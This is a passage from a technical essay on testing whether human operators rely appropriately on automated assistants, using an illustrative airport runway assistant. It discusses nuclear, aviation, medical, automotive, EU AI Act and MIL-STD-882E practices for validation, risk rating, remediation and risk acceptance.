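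Before the test, the crews train until their performance stops improving, but not on the test scenarios. The team writes down when each fault will occur, when the scenario will end, and what a staff member playing an outside engineer may tell the crew. Where possible, neither the crew nor the staff who deal with it directly should know beforehand what will happen in the scenario.

### Measures and limits

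Skilled operators can compensate for a bad design and reach a safe outcome despite high workload or a poor grasp of the situation, so a safe outcome alone does not validate the interface. O'Hara and colleagues therefore want measures at several levels: the plant's functions and equipment, the crew's tasks, situation awareness and workload, and physical matters such as reach and visibility. The tasks include those that the interface itself creates, such as finding the right display. Before a scenario starts, the validation team lists what the crew should do, so that it can identify omissions. It also records the crew's actual actions to find any that are wrong or unnecessary.

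The team can set the limits in four ways, shown here with illustrative examples from the runway:

- A *requirement* comes from engineering analysis: controllers must withdraw a bad order within 15 seconds.
- A *benchmark* comes from an accepted system: workload must be no higher than in the present tower without the assistant.
- A *norm* comes from repeated use of a measure on many systems, such as the scores that designers have come to regard as acceptable on a workload questionnaire.
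- *Expert judgement* covers matters such as teamwork, for which experienced supervisors might agree on a rating scale.

Expert judgement needs the most care, because supervisors who know that a scenario ended well may rate everything that led up to it more leniently. They should agree on what a poor rating means before the first session.

The average time can meet a limit even when one crew misses it. Suppose crews must withdraw an order within 15 seconds, and eight crews average 11 seconds but one of them takes 19. O'Hara and colleagues want to know whether any individual trial falls outside the acceptable range. They also want results well within the limits, because performance in the plant may vary more than it did in the test.

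The measures should lead to the same conclusion. If the spacing is always correct but workload is very high, the team has to find out why before it accepts the design. A failure may come from the design, from something artificial in the test or from too little data. The team should record a design failure as a finding, and repeat the test if the test caused the failure.

### From the simulator to the plant

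Operators can compare a simulated start-up with a real one, but they can't cause a real accident to check a simulated one. The prediction therefore depends on how closely the test resembles the plant, and some differences remain even with a good simulator. Crews in a simulator expect something to happen, and their cautious decisions have no real consequences. In 1985 an operator at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio did not start an emergency cooling method that the procedures called for. The method would have released radioactive water into the containment building and led to a long shutdown for cleaning. Tower controllers might likewise reject a doubtful order more readily in a simulator, where doing so delays no real passengers.

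The finished plant may also differ from the validated design, and validation usually leaves out organisational influences such as safety culture. O'Hara and colleagues therefore treat validation as one of several sources of evidence, each with its own weaknesses.

The number of crews also limits what a test can show. If eight crews each face a failure once and all handle it, the true rate at which crews mishandle it could still be as high as about 31% at the 95% confidence level. At the airport, a test of this size could reveal serious problems with the interface, but it couldn't support the claim that controllers reject 95% of bad orders.

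Boring and Lau argue that regulators generally want conclusive results about operators' performance, which the methods may not be able to provide. They point out that the NRC's guidance offers flexibility but no conclusive criteria for accepting a design. They propose starting evaluation earlier and combining the different kinds of evidence in a safety case.

### Scaling the review to new reactors

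The NRC's standard human factors review covers twelve elements, according to the NRC, from operating experience to monitoring performance in service. Its authors had large water-cooled reactors in mind. Some new reactors may run from a remote centre, use few or no operators on site, or rely on natural processes that make the reactor safe without human action. For applications under Part 53, the new licensing rule for such designs, NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) tells reviewers how to fit the review to the design in five steps:

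1. Describe the plant, its operation and the human actions that matter for safety.
2. Select the aspects of the design that may need a human factors review, based on risk, safety significance and uncertainty. Any request for an exemption must be included.
3. Choose which of the applicant's human factors activities to examine for each aspect.
4. Choose the standards to apply.
5. Assemble these choices into a plan with methods, staff and a schedule.

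Reviewers should start gathering information before the application arrives and finish the first version of their review plan while they decide whether to accept the application for review. Every plan for an operating licence should normally cover how the design divides functions between people and machines, the staffing plan, and the human actions important for safety. Reviewers have to decide whether each design also needs integrated system validation, because it is not on that list.

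This approach makes sense for a small reactor that really needs no human intervention, because testing its operators in a full programme of accident scenarios would reveal little. The danger is that an early assumption about people determines how much evidence anyone collects, as Boeing's assumption about pilots did. The NRC partly guards against this by requiring reviewers to check that the applicant's method was sound, even when the applicant concludes that no human action is important. Making uncertainty a reason for review also helps, since new designs have little operating experience.

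In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), human factors psychologists at the NRC, stress that a scaled review doesn't make human factors work less important during design. They also warn that operators who rarely intervene may lose track of the situation and then face a sudden surge of work. A reactor with fewer human actions may therefore need more careful tests of the few that remain.

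### How other industries divide the burden of proof

Nuclear reviewers can ask for tests of a complete control room with its crew. Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and cars divide the problem differently.

| Industry | What the evidence must show | Who provides it | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Crews can operate the plant safely | The applicant, to the NRC | Analyses, then simulator tests with licensed crews |
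| Airliners | Pilots can understand the equipment, intervene and manage foreseeable errors | The manufacturer, to an aviation authority | Analysis, experience with similar aircraft, simulator and flight tests |
| Medical devices | Intended users can carry out critical tasks safely | The manufacturer, to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or its counterparts elsewhere | Simulated use of the final design |
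| Road vehicles | Drivers can control failures, and foreseeable misuse does not create unreasonable risk | The manufacturer, to an approval authority in Europe; US manufacturers certify their own cars | Hazard ratings, driving tests, checks of driver monitoring |

### Aviation: assumptions about the crew

Section 25.1302 of the US rules for airliners requires equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously, and to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. The equipment must also, as far as practicable, enable the crew to manage errors that result from foreseeable use. The rule covers cockpits, so it wouldn't apply to the runway assistant.

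A separate rule limits how often equipment may fail dangerously. To apply it, manufacturers carry out a functional hazard assessment, in which analysts describe how they expect the crew to respond to each failure and the effects on the crew, the passengers and the aircraft. An assumption like Boeing's enters the analysis at this step. Neogi and colleagues report that a separate human factors team supplies the information about crews. If past experience is an inadequate guide, that team may need to run simulations with pilots.

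After the 737 MAX accidents, aviation authorities asked two committees of SAE, an engineering standards organisation, to address the problem, one responsible for development assurance and the other for human factors. A subcommittee has begun to draft reports on how the two groups of specialists should work together, starting with functional hazard assessments. But when the NASA-led team published its paper in May 2025, it found no well-established, agreed document that describes how to validate human-machine interactions in a safety assessment, or how much justification an assumption needs. Manufacturers follow their own internal processes, so two of them could make the same assumption about a crew's response, one based on a simulator study and the other on engineering judgement.

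Neogi and colleagues expect new aircraft to make this gap more important. Existing rules assume that the aircraft is a tool and the pilots are responsible for operating it safely. If software takes over part of the pilots' job, there will be fewer past cases to help predict how the pilots will respond.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes four levels of AI by the relationship between the system and its user. EASA (2026) explains them in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur. The runway examples are illustrative.

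| Level | Relationship | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI gathers or analyses information, with no direct link to a user or a decision | Software sorts last month's traffic records |
| 1 | The AI assists a person | The assistant suggests an order and waits for the controller |
| 2 | The AI and a person cooperate, and the AI may act under human oversight | The assistant sends a new order to approach, and the controller can reverse it |
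| 3 | The AI operates with limited or no human intervention at the time | The assistant manages the order itself |

A change in the default action could move the runway assistant from Level 1 to Level 2, even if its calculations stayed the same.

The detailed requirements are still proposals. In November 2025, EASA published draft specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the draft covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes human factors, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build the framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper that adds Level 3, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026).

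EASA recognises that users may trust AI too much or too little, and that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. Its suggested questions for applicants include whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. It also proposes that AI tools used by aviation organisations may not need formal qualification if their output is fully and independently verified. This is reasonable when a second program or a careful analyst repeats the work. If the check is a quick look by a busy person who usually finds the tool correct, the organisation would be justifying less testing of the tool by assuming, without testing, that the person does not rely on it too much.

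### Medicine: critical tasks and fifteen users

Manufacturers of medical devices commonly follow IEC 62366-1, an international usability standard. Under it, they describe who will use the device and where, identify errors that could cause harm, improve the interface through early tests, and then evaluate the finished design. The standard covers mistakes made in normal use but excludes "abnormal use", meaning deliberate conduct that the manufacturer could not reasonably control through the interface. If nurses under-rely on an alarm, silencing it because it is usually false, the manufacturer should ask whether a better alarm would have prevented this before classing it as abnormal use.

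The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors describes a similar final test. Participants represent the intended users and are not the manufacturer's employees. They use the final design under realistic conditions and attempt every critical task, which is any task where an error could cause serious harm. Observers record errors and close calls, then ask the participants what happened. The manufacturer has to explain the cause of each problem and whether changing the design further could reduce the risk. No fixed percentage of successes guarantees a pass.

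The customary minimum is 15 people in each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients. The FDA drew on a usability experiment in which random groups of 15 found at least 90% of the known problems. That result supports using 15 people to find common problems, but a manufacturer would need a larger study to claim that physicians reject 95% of wrong AI advice.

### Road vehicles: drivers who may not be watching

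ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in cars, rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well people can control it. Controllability is "simple" if at least 99% of drivers or other road users could avoid harm, "normal" if at least 90% could, and "difficult" below that. For a severe hazard in a common situation, changing controllability from difficult to simple lowers the required safety level from D, the strictest, to B. As in an aircraft's hazard assessment, engineers have to prove less about the machine when there is confidence in the human response.

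A common controllability test uses 20 drivers. If all 20 avoid harm, the manufacturer can be 95% confident only that at least about 86% of drivers would. To show with the same confidence that at least 99% would, it would need to test 299 drivers without a failure. The drivers also need enough experience with the system to rely on it as owners do.

A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver reading messages while the car steers. Manufacturers can't dismiss such misuse as the driver's fault, and driver monitoring is one of their main defences against it. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers newer driver-assistance systems in the EU and elsewhere, requires the car to monitor whether drivers remain engaged and to warn them if they don't. The United States relies more on investigations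 and recalls after cars are on the road, as the Tesla case illustrates.

Driver monitoring is the only method discussed here that checks the user's behaviour continuously during ordinary use. But the camera measures attention, and a driver can watch the road while assuming that the car will brake. Monitoring therefore can't replace a test of whether drivers intervene when the car doesn't brake.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

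The EU's AI Act applies across industries. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely, or over-rely, automatically on the system's output. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

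Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, because a controller who understands it can still accept a bad recommendation when six pilots are calling. Article 14 doesn't set a maximum rate of over-reliance or prescribe a test with wrong outputs, so a provider might try to comply with a warning and a training slide. The provider should instead show that people in the intended role catch errors, since oversight that regularly misses them is hard to call effective. Article 14 also covers under-reliance less fully. It requires that people be able to disregard the machine but doesn't require evidence that they use that ability well.

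In aviation, Article 14 takes effect mainly through the industry's own rules. EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal in response to the part of the Act that contains it. The runway assistant's supplier would therefore look to EASA's final specifications for the details.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, these requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed in May 2026 to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Providers can confirm the dates in the current consolidated text of the Act.

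### Testing trust or inferring it

If the assistant makes no mistakes in a scenario, a crew that checks every order will get the same result as a crew that checks none. Success at a task is good evidence about reliance only if blindly following the assistant, or ignoring it, would have led to failure.

Nuclear validation sometimes tests reliance directly. The measures that O'Hara and colleagues propose include situation awareness and workload but have no category for trust. However, their scenarios include failed instruments and automatic systems that people must monitor. A failed instrument tests over-reliance if it gives a plausible but wrong reading, whereas a blank screen mainly tests whether the crew can manage without it. Morrow and Hughes Green write that trust must be calibrated, but they describe validation in terms of workload, task performance and critical actions, so reviewers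 would still have to infer trust from those results.

In medicine, whether the final test measures reliance depends on the manufacturer's list of critical tasks. It does if the list includes "reject a wrong dose recommendation". If the list includes only "enter the dose", users could pass by copying whatever the AI recommends. Controllability tests in cars measure whether drivers intervene, but they reveal over-reliance only if the drivers have had time to develop it. In aviation, the expected crew response is already a claim about when pilots will rely on the machine and when they will take over, but there is no agreed way to validate it.

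Under-reliance is easier to miss because it usually causes only a delay. The airport could test for both errors by running two versions of the same scenario. In one, the assistant has the correct aircraft type and suggests a safe 60-second gap. In the other, the type is out of date and the gap should be 120 seconds. If the team limits both unnecessary rejections and bad acceptances, nobody can pass both versions by always accepting or always rejecting. Different crews should see the versions in different orders, with other work in between, so that they don't recognise the pair. This takes more simulator time, so the airport might reserve it for decisions where a wrong acceptance or rejection could cause an accident.

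## Rating findings and sending them to remediation

In the trial with planted errors, controllers at the invented airport accepted 40 of 100 wrong sequences, more than the 5% maximum claimed in the assurance case (all figures for this airport are illustrative). Somebody now has to decide how dangerous this finding is, what causes it and who can fix it. A team that rushes these questions can easily choose the fix that is quickest to arrange, such as an hour of training.

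The team records the finding, rates it, looks for the cause, gives it an owner, chooses a fix and retests. It can then close the finding, or a named authority can accept the risk that remains. The airport can draw on existing guidance for this procedure. The NRC has detailed guidance on which problems to correct and how to recheck them, and the US military's safety standard covers ratings, fixes and risk acceptance.

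### Recording the finding

The airport's record might look like this once the team has worked through the early steps:

| Entry | What the airport writes (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Condition | In simulated traffic, controllers accepted 40 of 100 sequences that broke the spacing rule |
| Claim at risk | Controllers reject at least 95% of orders that break the spacing |
| Evidence | Logs, trust ratings and interviews, linked by suggestion number |
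| Rating | Catastrophic and occasional, therefore high |
| Cause | In most cases, the controller assumed that somebody had confirmed the aircraft type |
| Owner | The supplier's head of software |
| Fix | Use the longest gap until a second source confirms the type |
| Retest | New controllers and new planted errors, with a count of rejected good orders as well |
| Decision | Open; the assistant stays out of service |

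The condition should describe only what happened. Writing "Controllers are complacent" would assume a cause before anyone had investigated it. The record names the affected claim because the finding is a defeater for it, and the claim stays unsupported until the finding is closed.

The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), which engineers call MIL-STD-882E, requires a similar record for every hazard. It includes the initial risk, the target risk, the fixes the team identified, the ones it selected, the check that the risk fell and each decision to accept risk. The contractor and the government both have access. At the airport, the supplier and the tower would need to share one record, or the supplier might close a finding that the tower still considers open. Rejected fixes are also worth recording, so that a later reviewer can see whether a design change was possible.

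### Rating severity and probability

Under MIL-STD-882E, a rating combines how bad the accident could be with how likely it is. An accident is *catastrophic* if it could cause death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. It is *critical* if it could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. *Marginal* accidents cost somebody at least a day of work, or at least $100,000, and *negligible* ones do less harm than that. (Environmental damage has its own scale within each category.)

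The probability levels refer to the life of the system. A *frequent* accident is likely to occur often in that time, and a *probable* one will occur several times. An *occasional* accident is likely to occur at some point, a *remote* one is unlikely but possible, and an *improbable* one is so unlikely that people may assume it will never happen. The two ratings together give the level of risk:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
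|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A further level, *eliminated*, is for hazards that no longer exist.

To rate the airport's finding, the team needs a rate of dangerous events. Earlier, 1 order in 1,000 broke the spacing rule. Suppose most of these miss the required gap by only a second or two, and a tenth are hazardous, which makes one hazardous suggestion per 10,000 movements. Controllers accept 40% of them. Later barriers, such as an alarm or an alert crew, fail to stop 1% of the accepted ones, and the runway handles 200,000 movements a year. Then

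*events a year* = 1/10,000 × 0.40 × 0.01 × 200,000 = 0.08,

or about one event every 12 years. If a fix cut acceptance to 10%, the result would be 0.02, or one event in 50 years.

An "event" is a take-off into the wake of a heavy jet after every check has failed. Many such flights would end safely, but the team has no good figure for how many, so it rates every event as a fatal accident. Over an illustrative service life of 20 years, 0.08 events a year amount to 1.6 events, which fits "occasional", so the risk is high. At 0.02 events a year, the total is 0.4, which fits "remote", and the risk drops to serious.

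The rating can depend on whether the analyst measures probability per movement or over the life of the system. The chance of an event per movement is 4 in 10 million, and the standard generally treats anything below one in a million as improbable, so an analyst who used that figure could rate the same hazard as medium. That would be a mistake, because the probability levels refer to the life of the system, but it is easy to miss when the rating appears without its calculation. The standard requires programmes to document any numerical definitions of probability that they use.

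### When the barriers depend on each other

The calculation multiplies averages, which is valid only if the failures are independent. They aren't independent at the airport, so 0.08 and 0.02 are both too low.

Suppose the later barriers are a spacing alarm and the crew, and each misses one dangerous gap in ten. If they fail independently, both miss the same gap 1% of the time. But half of the hazardous suggestions come from an out-of-date aircraft type, and the alarm takes the type from the same flight plan as the assistant. The alarm can't catch any of these, so the crew alone must catch them and misses 10%. Across all hazardous suggestions, the later barriers then fail 5.5% of the time, and the estimated rate rises from 0.08 events a year to 0.44.

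The controllers' mistakes also have the same cause. Suppose half of the 100 wrong sequences in the trial contained an out-of-date type. Those orders looked normal, and controllers accepted 35 of the 50. They accepted only 5 of the other 50, which contained more visible errors. The overall figure is still 40%, but the orders that controllers miss most often are now the ones that the alarm misses too. With 10 hazardous suggestions of each sort a year, the calculation becomes

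10 × 0.70 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.71 events a year,

about nine times the original figure.

A fix can also look better than it is. Suppose a lecture makes controllers more careful, so that they accept none of the visibly wrong orders but 20% of the orders with an out-of-date type. Average acceptance is 10%, as planned, but the result is 0.20 events a year instead of 0.02. That makes four events over 20 years, which fits "probable", so the risk is still high, although the simple calculation would have shown it falling to serious.

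Even the crew may be less independent than this example assumes, since a captain who hears a take-off clearance may infer that the tower has checked the gap. As a rough safeguard against overestimating independence, nuclear risk analysts set a minimum for the combined probability of several human errors in one accident sequence, and go below it only if they can justify a lower value. The airport could do the same, but it would learn more about what to fix from separate calculations for each cause.

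The 40% is also uncertain. Its 95% interval, 27% to 53%, would put the simple result between 0.05 and 0.11. This uncertainty matters much less here than the shared flight plan, so the team should find out where each barrier gets its data before paying for a bigger trial.

### Which problems may stay: the nuclear model

A team can't decide from a rating alone whether it has to fix a finding, because a project may have hundreds of minor findings and can't redesign everything. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), which the industry calls NUREG-0711, describes how NRC staff review an applicant's decisions about which human engineering discrepancies to fix. These are cases where the interface doesn't support a task, departs from a design guideline or misses a performance limit in validation.

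The applicant first analyses which tasks and plant systems each discrepancy affects and how important they are to safety. The NRC then expects the applicant to correct any discrepancy that could reduce the margin of safety below an acceptable level. Signs of this include breaking one of the plant's operating limits or failing a pass/fail measure in validation. If the possible effect on safety is less severe, the applicant has to correct the discrepancy or justify leaving it. The applicant should also correct problems that could affect the plant's output or the staff's efficiency.

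Some discrepancies are acceptable as they are because the rest of the design makes up for them. The applicant needs a technical reason for accepting them, for instance from recent research, current practice, a trade-off study or an engineering evaluation. At the airport, a colour with slightly too little contrast might stay if the same information also appears in clear text. The problem behind the 40% finding would have to be fixed because it fails a limit the team set before the trial.

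Whether a result automatically blocks a design depends on a much earlier decision, when applicants label each validation measure pass/fail or diagnostic. They must resolve discrepancies from pass/fail measures before the design is accepted, while diagnostic measures only help to explain performance. If the airport had labelled the acceptance of wrong orders "diagnostic", the same 40% result would not automatically have blocked the assistant.

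The NRC also expects applicants to judge discrepancies together. Suppose the airport has three minor findings about the mark for an unconfirmed aircraft type: the text is small, the colour resembles another mark, and a pop-up sometimes covers it. With any one of these problems alone, controllers would still notice 97% of the marks, which satisfies the claim that they notice at least 95%. If the effects are independent, all three together reduce the figure to 0.97³, or about 91%, and the claim fails. A committee that dismissed the findings one by one would miss the combined effect. Sorting the findings by the claim they affect makes such groups easier to spot.

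Several discrepancies can also indicate a wider problem. When reviewers find several wrong labels, the NRC suggests they may want to examine the labelling more completely. Because the assistant treated an unconfirmed aircraft type as fact, the airport team should check whether it does the same with other unconfirmed data, such as an old wind reading.

Fixes also need to be considered together, because two sensible corrections to one display can be incompatible. The NRC warns that many small modifications can leave a control room with inconsistent displays, and that training may not keep up. One large change avoids the intermediate stages but alters more of the operators' work at once. For the runway assistant, it would probably be better for the supplier to release a single tested update than a new screen every month, unless one of the fixes is too urgent to wait.

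### Letting the cause decide the destination

The trial's linked records can help explain why the assistant suggested each accepted bad order and why the controller let it through. In this illustrative breakdown, the first row concerns the suggestion, and the other rows divide the 40 acceptances by the controller's main reason.

| What the records show | Destination | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
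| In 35 of the 40 orders, the assistant relied on an out-of-date type | Machine | Use the longest gap until a second source confirms the type |
| In 22, the controller assumed that somebody had confirmed the type | Interface | Show the source of the type; alert the controller when two sources differ |
| In 9, the controller had doubts but was busy with pilots | Division of tasks | Have software compare the types, or add a second controller at busy hours |
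| In 4, the controller followed a tower instruction to question only orders that carry a warning | Procedure | Rewrite the instruction |
| In 3, the controller didn't know that the type came from the flight plan | Training | Practise with wrong flight plans |
| In 2, the runway had just changed direction and the assistant's predictions were poor | Limits on use | Disable the assistant for half an hour after each change |

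To check a proposed cause, the team can ask whether a rested, experienced controller with the same screen and workload would have done better. If not, the individual is probably not at fault. The team can also test the cause before paying for the complete fix by running a few sessions in which only the display changes. If controllers still accept the bad orders, the team should look for another cause.

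When a finding has several causes, the team should split it into linked findings with one owner each. Each owner must have the power to make the change. A training manager can't rewrite the assistant's software, so if the team sends a finding to the training department because it is "about controllers", the department will almost certainly respond with a training course. The original finding should stay open until a retest shows that the changes work together.

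### Choosing among fixes

MIL-STD-882E ranks fixes in what it calls the system safety design order of precedence, from most to least effective:

| Order of preference | Example for the runway (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard through the choice of design | Use the longest gap for every departure, whatever its type |
| Alter the design to make an accident less likely or less severe | Use the longest gap only while the type is unconfirmed |
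| Add an engineered feature or device that interrupts the accident | Block any order whose gap is too short for the type that the crew reports |
| Add a warning device | Sound an alert when the crew's report and the flight plan differ |
| Use signs, procedures, training or protective equipment | Teach controllers to ask for the type before they accept an order |

The programme moves down the list only when the better options aren't feasible or don't reduce the risk enough. It can consider cost, so the airport doesn't have to choose the top option, which would sharply reduce the runway's capacity. But the programme has to explain why it chose a lower one.

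Training and procedures come last because they depend on every controller doing the right thing every time, even on a busy night. New staff arrive and old habits return. The Department of Defense says that training and warnings can never justify rating a hazard as eliminated, and that programmes should avoid relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone when an accident could be catastrophic or critical. By that second rule, a course should not be the airport's only answer to the 40% finding. The breakdown of causes supports the same conclusion, because only 3 of the 40 acceptances came from a lack of knowledge.

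Organizations are still usually tempted to choose retraining because it is cheap, can start next week and doesn't require a new contract with the supplier. It also spares people from admitting that the design was wrong. Before the Tempe crash, Uber retrained nine operators who had broken its phone ban, but the camera alerts came only after the crash. Training makes more sense as a temporary measure while engineers prepare a design change, or as a necessary addition to one, since controllers have to learn what a new alert means.

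Some interface changes rank lower than designers may expect. The standard groups labels and other visual graphics with signs, so a permanent note that reads "type from flight plan" arguably belongs at the bottom of the list with training. An alert that appears only when two sources differ is a warning device, which ranks one step higher. A limit on use can also rank differently depending on how it is enforced. It is a procedure if a controller has to remember to switch the assistant off after a change of runway direction, but an engineered feature if the software switches itself off.

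The order is a sound default, but a higher-ranked fix may not work better in a particular case, so the retest has to show whether it worked. A warning that is wrong 20 times out of 21 may do less good than a well-practised radio call, and automatic blocking can leave controllers with so few bad orders to catch that they stop looking for them.

### Retesting before anyone closes the finding

MIL-STD-882E requires the programme to verify that it made the change and validate that the change is effective. A team that does only the first closes the finding only on paper. For example, the supplier installs the new software and someone marks the finding "done", but nobody checks whether controllers now reject bad orders. To prevent this, the record could have separate entries for "installed" and "worked", and someone other than the owner could decide when to fill in the second. The NRC similarly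 requires people who did not do the original analysis to check validation data.

In the nuclear model, the applicant generally rechecks a correction with the method that found the problem. A label that failed a guideline check needs another guideline check, and a problem found in simulator trials with crews normally needs new trials. The applicant can use a different method with good reason. For example, if several corrections have substantially changed part of the interface, it may validate the final design to see their net effect. The recheck must also show that the correction has not created a new discrepancy. Later, the applicant compares the installed control room with the validated design and confirms that it has resolved every discrepancy.

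Acceptance criteria published by the NRC allow a control room to satisfy each validation scenario either at the first attempt or after the applicant has remedied the failures. This is sensible if the remedy works, but crews can also pass by luck when it doesn't. If crews mishandle a scenario 30% of the time, eight crews will all succeed only about 6% of the time. If the applicant tests up to five times, making changes that achieve nothing, the chance of at least one clean result rises to about 26%. The record should therefore include every attempt, and the team should decide beforehand how many it will allow.

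Suppose the supplier makes the airport assistant use the longest gap when an aircraft's type is unconfirmed, and adds an alert. The assistant will still make some wrong suggestions, so the retest has to measure both how often it makes them and how often controllers accept them. Twenty new controllers again face 100 wrong sequences, including errors that the longest gap can't prevent, and accept 10.

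This is a large improvement, but the result neither refutes the claim that controllers accept at most 5% nor gives it good support. With the same assumption as before about how similar one person's answers are, the 95% interval runs from roughly 2% to 18%. The team can improve the design again, run a larger trial or narrow the assistant's use. It could also propose a weaker claim, but it would have to do so openly, recalculate the risk and get a decision from somebody with the authority to accept that risk.

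The team also has to measure the share of good orders that controllers reject. If that share has risen from 10% to 25%, the alert may be sounding too often, and the correction has led to a new finding of under-reliance.

### Who may accept the remaining risk

MIL-STD-882E defines acceptable risk as the risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. This definition leaves the limit to that authority, so the choice of authority is important.

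The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on the engineering of defence systems, sets who can accept a risk according to its level. A programme manager can accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to an official at the level of a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes. High risks go to the top acquisition official of the military service or agency, or of the whole department. This was still the latest version listed in the *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the department's acquisition university, as of the log's newest entry, dated April 2026.

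A representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The representative must be at a level equivalent to the accepting authority's, which makes it harder for a senior official to overrule the people who will be exposed. The authority must accept the risk before the exposure begins, in tests as well as in normal service. Acceptance covers a particular configuration of the system, and the authority must decide again if later information shows that the risk is higher or lower than people thought.

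Local rules can use the same words differently. At one U.S. Air Force test complex, a risk that is "serious" in MIL-STD-882E counts as "medium" in the complex's own matrix. A reader who sees only "medium" in an assurance case should check which matrix the author used.

The runway assistant is civilian, so these offices have no authority over it, but the airport could adopt the principle. In an illustrative scheme, the tower's manager can accept medium and low risks, the director of the company that runs the tower can accept serious ones with the agreement of a controllers' representative, and only the regulator can accept high ones. If the fix has cut acceptance to 10%, the simple calculation gives 0.02 events a year, which makes the risk serious, and the director can sign. If half of the remaining hazardous suggestions still share a faulty source with the alarm, the risk may be high, and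 the regulator would have to decide. The team should show both calculations to whoever signs.

The record of a risk acceptance needs the name of the person who accepted the risk, the date, the size of the remaining risk, the reasons for tolerating it and the conditions under which the acceptance applies. A failed claim remains unsupported after the risk is accepted. If controllers accept 10% of bad orders, that figure has to stay in the assurance case even after the director has signed the acceptance.

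### Does the military standard suit human-machine teams?

CRUSER, the research consortium at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that commanders remain responsible for what their forces do and will avoid even advanced systems that they don't trust. It says that earning their trust requires clarifying who is responsible for the behaviour of the machine and of the team, and that methods such as MIL-STD-882E "do not rise to this challenge".

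CRUSER makes this argument in a short problem statement without a worked example, and part of it needs qualification. The standard includes people in its definition of a system and covers human interfaces in its search for hazards. It is also unusually clear about who accepts a risk. But signing off on a risk before deployment doesn't settle who must notice a bad order during operations, or whether that person has the time and information to do so.

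The standard's rules for software illustrate the gap. How rigorously software must be developed and tested depends on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. The top category of control is for software that can cause an accident without any possibility of safe detection and intervention. A lower category covers software whose commands somebody else has to complete, provided that there are independent safeguards and redundant sources of information. A supplier might put the runway assistant in the lower category because a controller has to accept each order. That would be unsafe, because in the trial controllers accepted 40% of the wrong orders and the aircraft type had only one source. The lower category's definition does not require the supplier to measure how often people intervene successfully.

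A severity and probability rating also doesn't show how a controller's miss rate changes when the assistant becomes more reliable. The airport can add this information by linking each rating to a claim about reliance and recalculating the risk whenever the assistant's error rate changes. This would fix much of the problem without a new standard, but it wouldn't answer CRUSER's question about responsibility.

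The Pentagon has been considering a revision of MIL-STD-882E. At a 2023 conference of NDIA, a US defence industry association, one speaker pointed out that the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical group had identified 62 gaps and was ranking them by priority. The options were to revise the standard, adopt a non-government one or combine the two, and a revision could come in stages as MIL-STD-882F and then 882G. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1, an amendment of September 2023, as the current version.

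The main parts of the procedure are likely to remain whatever the Pentagon chooses. According to slides from NDIA (2023), a replacement would have to include an order of precedence for fixes, formal acceptance of risk, hazard tracking, and analysis of hazards that involve people as well as hardware and software.

### Raising trust when the machine needs improving

With findings about under-reliance, the temptation is instead to raise people's confidence in the assistant and close the finding once they accept more good orders. In the illustrative trial, controllers rejected 90 of 900 good orders. Suppose the airport's managers dislike the resulting delays and launch a campaign with success stories, encouraging statistics and a reminder to "trust the system". Controllers now accept 97% of good orders, up from 90%, and the managers want to close the finding.

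If the campaign has changed only the controllers' willingness to accept suggestions, their *d′* (how well they tell good orders from bad) stays at about 1.5, and acceptance of bad orders must rise from 40% to about 63%. The same change that reduced delays then also increases dangerous events on the runway from 0.08 a year to about 0.13, even by the simple calculation, which is too optimistic.

The interviews suggest that a better fix is for the supplier to make the changes the hazard analysis called for, since many of the rejections followed a week of pointless reshuffles. If the changes raised *d′* to 2.5, controllers could accept 95% of good orders and only about 20% of bad ones, which would result in about 0.04 events a year. Trust might rise as well, but the team should close the finding only if both error rates have fallen.

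## Watching the assumptions in service and reopening the case

Suppose the supplier improves the runway assistant until it passes the retest, a named authority accepts the remaining risk and the airport puts it into service. The evidence in the assurance case comes from one version of the software, one year's traffic and controllers who had just trained on the assistant, all of which will change.

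Controllers adapt first. In the opening weeks they might take 12 seconds to consider a suggestion and look at the aircraft type, and a year later they might take three (illustrative figures). They also get less practice at ordering traffic unaided, so they become less skilled at it.

Different operating conditions can raise the error rate even if the software stays the same. In an earlier illustrative example, the assistant was right 99% of the time in steady wind and 80% of the time just after a change of runway direction, and 10% of its suggestions came just after such a change. If a windier season doubles that share to 20%, wrong suggestions rise from 2.9% to 4.8% of the total.

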